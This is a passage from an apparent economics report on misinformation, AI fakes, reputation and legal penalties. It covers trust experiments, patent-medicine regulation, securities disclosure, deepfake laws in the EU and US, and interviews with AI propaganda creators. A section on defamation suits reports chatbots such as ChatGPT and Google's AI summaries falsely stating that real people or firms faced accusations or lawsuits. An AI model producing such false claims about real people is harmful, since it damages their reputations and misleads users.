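The payments people asked for overstate how much they object to falsehood in particular. In the last experiment, 71 per cent wanted money to share a typical false story about COVID-19, but 57 per cent also wanted money to share a true one. Many people apparently don't want to post news at all. The answers were also hypothetical, and the 9 per cent who would share every false story for nothing made 37 per cent of all the offers to share for free.

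The trust experiments also made lies easy to notice, because Altay and colleagues chose false stories that people in an earlier test had found much less plausible than the true ones. In the repeated game, they measured what happens after a lie is detected, not how likely detection is. A convincing AI-made fake might not reduce trust in its source until someone exposed it.

Quick reactions from other users could make exposure more likely. *Fighting Fake News with Peer Feedback* (Asako, Kamijo and colleagues, 2026) models people who receive news from sources of unknown quality and decide whether to share it. They gradually learn from likes and critical comments how good their sources are, and those with bad sources stop sharing. But the model predicts more fake news when people care about their reputation than when they care about accuracy itself. Someone who wants to look well informed may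 share a doubtful story, hoping it turns out to be true.

### Demand for a trusted newspaper

If AI fakes make people doubt everything, readers might stop paying for any news, or they might value a reliable newspaper more because the alternatives have got worse. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily. In early 2025, about 17,000 readers, 94 per cent subscribers, took one of two short quizzes. In one, they had to pick out AI-generated images from three pairs of pictures. In the other, they had to say where similar pictures had been taken. Readers got 28 per cent of the AI questions right, compared with 88 per cent of the others.

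The AI quiz made readers more worried about misinformation and slightly less trusting of every outlet, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. But among the roughly 6,000 readers whose behaviour the researchers could track, those who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's site 2.5 per cent more often over the next three days. After five months, about 3 per cent of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4 per cent of the others. So demand for a source can rise while trust in it falls, if people's trust in the alternatives matters more.

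In a July 2026 update, Campante and colleagues (2026) report some limits to the effect. The extra visits faded within weeks and came from people who were already heavy readers of the site, while light readers did not change their habits. The quiz had no effect on how much people said they would pay for news. In a survey a year later, people who had taken the AI quiz were no more worried about misinformation than other respondents.

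The result is encouraging for newspapers with a strong reputation, since it means fakes can increase h, the income from honesty. It provides little evidence about readers who have no trusted newspaper, or about a new and honest outlet that nobody has heard of. The readers also took a quiz from the newspaper, which may have reminded them why they subscribed, whereas fakes encountered outside the study might only confuse them. A larger trial with about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), tested an article that taught readers to spot fake videos, but its registration page gives no results.

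### When loyalty pays better than accuracy

Reputation could also work against truth. Partisan audiences may want a source that defends their side, and they may dismiss a fact-check as an attack from the other side. If a partisan site loses only a tenth of its readers when it is caught lying, it is in the same position as the agent who loses one merchant in ten. With the earlier numbers, lying is profitable even if fact-checkers catch every lie. Prestige can make this worse, because followers who copy a respected partisan may defend a false claim instead of questioning it.

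Altay and colleagues found that people tolerate false stories favouring their own party less than this argument implies. Such a story reduced trust in its source by 0.95 points, almost as much as a politically neutral false story did. However, the outlets were invented, so participants had no long-standing loyalty to them and no friends who read them. Participants also judged the source in private, with no one to impress. The experiment therefore shows that partisans care about accuracy when loyalty to an outlet and social pressure are absent.

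Participants also trusted sources less if those sources' stories favoured the other party. A partisan outlet can therefore lose trust by reporting an unwelcome truth. On election night in 2020, Fox News correctly projected that Joe Biden had won Arizona. Many of its conservative viewers were furious, and some switched to Newsmax, a smaller rival that was more sympathetic to Donald Trump's claims of fraud. Internal messages later made public in court show that Fox staff worried about losing viewers.

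The repeated game can include this pressure. Suppose telling the truth about a sensitive subject loses a source readers worth u that month, while a lie about it still brings in g. Lying is then worth g + u more than telling the truth, and honesty pays only when δ·d·h ≥ (1 − δ)·(g + u). If u is also 2, the necessary chance of detection rises from 11 to 21 per cent. The source loses the income h only if readers leave when they find out about the lie.

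The size and mix of the audience therefore matter a lot. A newspaper that needs readers from both parties loses some of them whenever it lies for either side. Advertisers in the growing cities of the 1890s wanted as many readers as possible. A newsletter can survive on a few thousand subscribers who all agree with each other. AI makes it cheaper to write a separate newsletter for each such group, so more sources may be able to survive without any readers who want to prove them wrong.

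Loyalty has less influence where mistakes seriously harm the audience. An investor who shares a newsletter's politics will still cancel it after losing money on its advice, but a false political belief rarely harms readers enough to make them cancel.

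## Laws and penalties against false claims

The risk of losing an audience doesn't deter a liar whose followers stay loyal, or one who plans to be gone before anyone discovers the lie. A court can punish both kinds of liar if someone can find them. Legal penalties have worked best against sellers with a fixed address and property to lose, but they have also silenced people who were telling the truth.

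### When a penalty deters

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a choice that depends on its expected cost. On this view, a penalty F deters a lie that brings in g if

p·F > g

where p is the chance that the liar ends up paying. If a false story earns $10,000 and the fine is $100,000, the fine deters the lie only if p is above 10 per cent.

Suppose a lie earns its publisher $10,000 and the fine is $100,000. There is an 80 per cent chance that someone notices the lie and complains, a 50 per cent chance that investigators can then identify the publisher, and a 50 per cent chance that they can prove the case and collect the fine. The publisher therefore has a 20 per cent chance of paying, and the expected penalty of $20,000 is enough to deter the lie. If the publisher hides behind anonymous accounts with AI-written life stories, the chance of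 identification might fall to 2 per cent. The expected penalty would then be only $800, and deterring the lie would take a fine of more than $1.25 million, a sum few individuals could pay.

Raising the fine also discourages honest people from publishing. If a truthful reporter has a 1 per cent chance of a wrongful conviction, the higher fine raises the expected cost of publishing from $1,000 to $12,500. The reporter can't ignore the fine as an anonymous liar can, because the reporter publishes under a real name.

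Producing more messages can make a liar easier to catch. If one person runs 1,000 accounts and investigators have an independent 0.1 per cent chance of tracing each, they have a 63 per cent chance of tracing at least one. But accounts that run on the same software are usually hidden in the same way, so the real chance is probably much lower.

Lawmakers can also penalise those who are easier to find than the liar, such as the platform that carried the lie, the company that advertised beside it or the provider of the AI model that generated it. Pressure on the few banks that handled spammers' payments was promising for the same reason. Making model providers pay for false output would also give them more reason to build in safeguards.

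These companies may block too much. Suppose a platform earns $1 from a post but owes $1,000 if the post is unlawful. The platform then has a financial incentive to delete any post with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of being unlawful. Among posts just above that threshold, it would delete about 999 lawful ones for each unlawful one.

### Patent medicines

Patent medicines were branded remedies that Americans could buy without a prescription (few had patents). Most contained little more than alcohol, sugar and vegetable matter, but their makers advertised them as cures for cancer, tuberculosis and epilepsy, often with invented testimonials. Spending on them per person, in 2009 dollars, rose from $0.39 in 1810 to $12.69 in 1889 (Troesken 2010, *The Elasticity of Demand With Respect to Product Failures*).

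Reputation did little to stop these sellers, because sick people kept trying new remedies. In the simplest version of Troesken's model, someone with no medical knowledge who has seen f remedies fail gives the next one a 1/(1 + f) chance of working. If a cure is worth $500 to that person, the next bottle still seems worth $1 after 499 failures. Doctors who admitted they couldn't cure cancer were at a disadvantage against sellers who promised a cure.

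Newspapers earned a lot from the advertisements and had little reason to investigate them. There were exceptions, such as the *Ladies' Home Journal*, which banned the advertisements in 1892, according to Revolutions in Communication's *Advertising Regulation*. In November 1905, the journalist Mark Sullivan revealed in *Collier's* magazine that medicine makers could cancel their advertising contracts if the state passed a law that hurt their business. *Collier's* was also running "The Great American Fraud", a ten-part exposé of the industry by Samuel Hopkins Adams.

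*The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2004) compares Senate votes before and after these articles. In 1903, senators from states with large patent-medicine industries were less likely to support considering a food and drug bill. By February 1906, that link was no longer statistically significant, and senators from states with a stronger women's temperance movement were more likely to vote for the bill. The comparison can't separate the effect of the articles from that of other changes, such as President Theodore Roosevelt's support.

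The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned labels that were "false or misleading in any particular" on drugs sold across state lines. Makers also had to declare 11 dangerous ingredients, including alcohol, morphine and cocaine. The maximum fine for a first offence was $200, but courts often imposed little more than $50, and a government chemist complained that some firms treated the fines as a licence fee (Swann, 2006, *How Chemists Pushed for Consumer Protection*). Troesken quotes a doctor who wrote in 1882 that a mixture costing 15 cents sold for a dollar. At those prices, the profit on about 60 bottles would cover a $50 fine, leaving aside advertising and distribution, so even certain detection could not have deterred a large firm.

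The Supreme Court then narrowed the law in *United States v. Johnson* (1911). The defendant sold "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer", allegedly knowing that it did not work. Justice Holmes, who later wrote the *Abrams* dissent, wrote for the majority that the Act covered false statements about what a drug was, but not about what it could cure. He doubted that Congress had meant to set standards "in regions where opinions are far apart". Three justices dissented. President Taft protested that the ruling endangered more than 150 cases.

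Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which banned "false and fraudulent" claims of curative effect. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States* (1916), but the word "fraudulent" meant that prosecutors had to prove the seller knew the claim was false. The makers of Banbar, a horsetail extract sold as a treatment for diabetes, won their case even though the government showed that patients were dying while taking it instead of insulin.

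*A Normal Market* argues that patent-medicine makers in England during the Industrial Revolution believed in their products, which resembled what doctors prescribed. A law against fraud can't stop a seller who believes his own claims, even if the medicine is deadly.

Another disaster led to stronger laws. In 1937, more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent that its maker had not tested for safety. Prosecutors could charge the maker only with misbranding, on the grounds that an "elixir" had to contain alcohol and this one had none. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made companies submit new drugs to the Food and Drug Administration before selling them, and let prosecutors bring misbranding cases without proving fraud. The Wheeler-Lea Act of the same year let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against false advertising even if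 it did not harm a competitor.

### Whether false medical claims declined

There is little evidence that these laws reduced false claims. Law and Libecap note that few scholars have studied the effects of the 1906 Act systematically, and conclude that the patent-medicine industry "was never successfully regulated" under it. Spending per person kept rising, to $26.07 in 1919 and $44.89 in 1939. But spending doesn't measure false claims, since a firm could tone down its labels and still sell more. The 1906 Act covered labels but not newspaper advertisements, so a firm could also move a promised cure from its label to an advertisement.

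There are some signs of improvement. Swann writes that the Act's passage persuaded many companies to stop the practices it banned, and Binghamton University's *Kilmer Quackery* describes how regulation curtailed one well-known firm's advertising. Brecher (1972), in *The Consumers Union Report on Licit and Illicit Drugs*, cites evidence that opiate addiction fell modestly between the 1890s and 1914, and credits the labelling rules and public campaigns. The fall seems to have begun before the rules took effect, so labels can't explain all of it.

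The law probably worked best on facts that a chemist could test. A laboratory could find undeclared morphine in any bottle on sale, so sellers who hid it were likely to be caught, but it could not show what a seller believed about cancer. The 1938 Act made cases easier to win, and its rules on new drugs put the initial burden of proof on the maker, much as journals require authors to supply evidence before publication.

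### What companies must tell investors

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress took a similar approach to finance. The Securities Act of 1933 requires companies to publish specified facts in a registration document before selling shares to the public. If the document contains an important false statement, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. They can also sue its directors, underwriters and accountants, who can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly. The Act therefore gives several people with money and professional reputations a reason to check each claim. A second law, passed in 1934, requires listed companies to keep reporting after the sale.

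Economists disagree about how much these laws achieved. George Stigler (1964) compared new share issues from the 1920s with those from after the Second World War and found that investors had done little better under the new rules. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied that Stigler's data contained errors and that a corrected comparison favoured regulation. George Benston (1973) found no measurable benefit from the 1934 law for shareholders in companies that had not previously published their sales.

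Later studies were more favourable. Carol Simon (1989) found that before 1933, buyers of new companies' shares outside the New York Stock Exchange tended to overpay, and that this stopped after the Act. Returns also became less variable, which suggests that investors had better information, though the Act may also have kept risky companies off the market. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) studied a 1964 law that extended the reporting rules to large companies whose shares did not trade on an exchange. From the time the law was proposed until it took effect, shares in the most affected companies rose 11.5 to 22.1 per cent more than comparable shares. Investors apparently valued the rules, although some of the gain may have come at the expense of company insiders.

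Disclosure has not ended fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2024) estimated how much fraud normally goes unnoticed by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002. These companies had to find new auditors and faced unusually close scrutiny, which exposed frauds that might otherwise have stayed hidden. The researchers estimate that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10 per cent of large American public companies are committing securities fraud in any year. If a fraud has a one-in-three chance of detection, the penalty has to be at least three times the gain to deter it. Detection is this low even though the companies have audited accounts and known addresses, which investigators lack when they look into an anonymous political post.

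### When the law punished true claims

Officials with the power to punish falsehood can make mistakes or use that power to protect themselves. England's Licensing Act of 1662 required printers to get official approval before publishing and limited the number of master printers. Dangerous lies still spread while the Act was in force. In 1678, Titus Oates invented a Catholic plot to kill the king, and English courts sent more than a dozen innocent men to their deaths. In Italy, Galileo obtained a licence for his book arguing that the Earth moves around the Sun, but the Inquisition banned it in 1633.

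Parliament let press licensing in England lapse for good in 1695. The Commons, drawing on notes by the philosopher John Locke, objected to monopolies, fees and delays more than to limits on freedom of thought. Three new London newspapers appeared that year, and a daily followed in 1702. Towns such as Norwich and Bristol soon had their own papers. Lies spread too, and in 1710 the writer Jonathan Swift complained that "Falsehood flies, and the Truth comes limping after it". English readers could now compare rival accounts, though it is hard to say whether they were better informed on balance.

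Governments could still prosecute authors after publication for seditious libel, and truth was no defence. The American Sedition Act of 1798 punished only "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government and let defendants prove that what they wrote was true, but prosecutors used it only against critics of President John Adams's party. Congressman Matthew Lyon was convicted for writing, among other things, that Adams had a thirst for pomp, an opinion that no evidence can prove or disprove. Voters re-elected Lyon during his four months in jail.

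At the end of December 2019, the doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues in Wuhan about patients with an illness resembling SARS. Police made him sign a statement admitting to "false comments". The illness was COVID-19, a close relative of SARS, so his warning was substantially correct. China's Supreme People's Court later published a commentary suggesting that the public might have been safer if people had believed the "rumour".

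In these cases, unlike that of Dr Johnson's cancer tablets, the officials had a stake in the answer, and nobody had a reliable test of whether the statement was true. Authorities are most likely to make mistakes early in a crisis, when a false alarm and an accurate warning can look the same.

### Labels and platform duties in Europe

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required publishers to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest and deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, audio or video of real people, places or events (IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). National authorities enforce the rules, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The European Commission lets companies show compliance by following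 a voluntary code of practice.

These rules apply according to how a message was made, whether or not it is true. A publisher need not label a false article that a person wrote, but must label an accurate one that a model wrote, unless a person reviews it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt in August 2026, argues that the EU aimed the law at a threat that never really materialised and that honest users will bear most of the burden. Labels could still make networks of AI personas riskier to run, but their operators are the least likely to comply. By December 2026 the rules had been in force for only four months, too short a time to measure their effect.

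The EU's Digital Services Act imposes broader duties on large platforms, which must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate or face fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for selling blue check marks that looked like proof of identity, keeping a poor public record of its advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. It did not penalise X for any false post. The check marks concern counterfeit prestige, and the other two failings make lies harder to detect, so enforcing such rules could raise p without officials deciding what is true.

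### American laws against deepfakes

American lawmakers have less freedom to punish false claims. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours, and most of the justices rejected the idea that a statement loses constitutional protection just because it is false. Fraud and defamation remain punishable because they cause specific harm to someone.

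Federal action has focused on specific harms. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, of people without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC banned fake reviews in 2024, with penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. Per-violation penalties suit automated production because they grow with the number of fakes, provided that someone can trace the sender.

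Pursuing intermediaries can also help, as a case from New Hampshire shows. In January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged calls that used an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice to urge voters to skip the state's primary election. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but a state jury acquitted him of criminal charges. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers' identities more carefully. That settlement could stop other callers too, whether or not Kramer pays his fine.

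State laws on election deepfakes have had mixed results in court (Fortune, 2026). Judges have blocked California's. In September 2026, a federal judge barred Montana from enforcing its disclosure rule against a former legislator and a political committee (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). The judge found that the rule probably violated the First Amendment (Ibrahim, 2026, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*). In February 2026, an appeals court left Minnesota's 2023 ban in force, but only because the legislator who wanted it suspended had waited 16 months to ask (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*). The court did not decide whether the ban is constitutional.

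A valid law may still not reach the people responsible. In 2019, Texas made it a crime, punishable by up to a year in jail, to publish a deceptive video within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate. The law seems to cover the false video about James Talarico, which appeared two weeks before the vote, but a Texas prosecutor can't arrest the group in Russia behind it.

Minnesota has gone further by penalising the companies that supply the technology. Its 2026 law on "nudification" allows fines of up to $500,000 each time a company lets a user create a fake nude image of a real person (Kosseff, 2026, *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*). The company is liable even if it tried to prevent the image or did not know about it. The state therefore need not prove what anyone was thinking, which avoids the problem in the Banbar case. In an interview for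 MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026), Kosseff asked whether the threat of fines might also discourage lawful uses of the technology.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law. In September, a federal court again refused to block it, finding that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). An appeals court was reviewing the case in November. Even if Minnesota wins, the same approach would be harder to defend for political claims, because people disagree more about whether a political claim is false than about whether a fake nude image is harmful.

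### Suing over what a chatbot wrote

People can also sue when an AI system generates false and damaging claims about them. The radio host Mark Walters brought the first such case to reach a judgment in the United States, suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him to a journalist as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and quickly realised that the accusation was false. Walters also could not show that OpenAI had been careless or that the statement had caused any loss.

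Plaintiffs with clearer losses may do better. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google because Google's AI summaries falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. Some customers cancelled contracts. In August 2025, Meta settled a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its chatbot.

These cases, like those under the Sherley Amendment, raise the problem of proving a speaker's state of mind. American public figures suing for defamation must show that a publisher knew a statement was false or seriously doubted it, but usually no employee of an AI company sees a chatbot's statement before the user does. A court could instead ask whether the company ignored a complaint or failed to take reasonable precautions. Either test would encourage companies to correct known errors, but neither would help someone who never learns what a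 chatbot told a stranger.

In 2024 the FTC tried to hold a provider responsible for what its customers might do. It brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed fake reviews from a few words, and obtained an order banning the company from offering the service. The FTC cancelled the order in December 2025, after a change of government, saying that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

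### Creators who stopped hiding their use of AI

The best evidence of how makers of AI propaganda respond to legal risk comes from interviews in India and Taiwan around their 2024 elections. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people for *Generative Propaganda*, which has the same title as a separate study of DC Weekly. In Taiwan, the interviewees were fact-checkers, officials and others who work against manipulation. In India, they also included influencers, political consultants and founders of AI companies.

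Several Indian creators became more careful after getting into legal trouble or hearing about other people's. An influencer paid more attention to facts after an arrest, and founders of AI companies turned down requests they considered unethical. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs one of these companies, temporarily stopped making deepfakes after a fake video of an actress caused a national scandal, and later added visible watermarks. Others made their images look cartoonish so that nobody could accuse them of deception. Influencers also feared losing work if clients found out they had misled people.

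Obvious use of AI did not necessarily make the material less persuasive. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said of one such image that people who understand the narrative "do not care whether the image is real". The law may have reduced deception without reducing propaganda. An obvious cartoon of a politician as a saint or a thief makes no factual claim a court could test, but it can still change how voters see that politician.

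Legal risk had little effect on anonymous troll groups and operators abroad. Some Indian creators also used AI to vary the wording of mass posts to hide the coordination from fact-checkers. Sexual deepfakes and fraudulent advertisements remained common in both places. Daepp and colleagues explain that fraudsters are already breaking the law, so using AI adds little to their risk.

The study relies on interviews, and creators had reason to present themselves as responsible. The researchers interviewed no creators in Taiwan, where sharing deepfakes of candidates is a crime. The study can't show how many deceptive videos would have appeared without the legal risk.

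One observation suggests that being identifiable matters more than the size of a penalty. Indian fact-checkers noticed that people made fewer fake voices with ElevenLabs' software after the company introduced a fee of $1 a month. The fee was small, but paying it linked each user to a bank account or card in a real person's name. Nobody has tested this explanation, and users could switch to free software on their own computers. Payment records could also help a government find its critics, so Daepp and colleagues want strict limits on who can see them.
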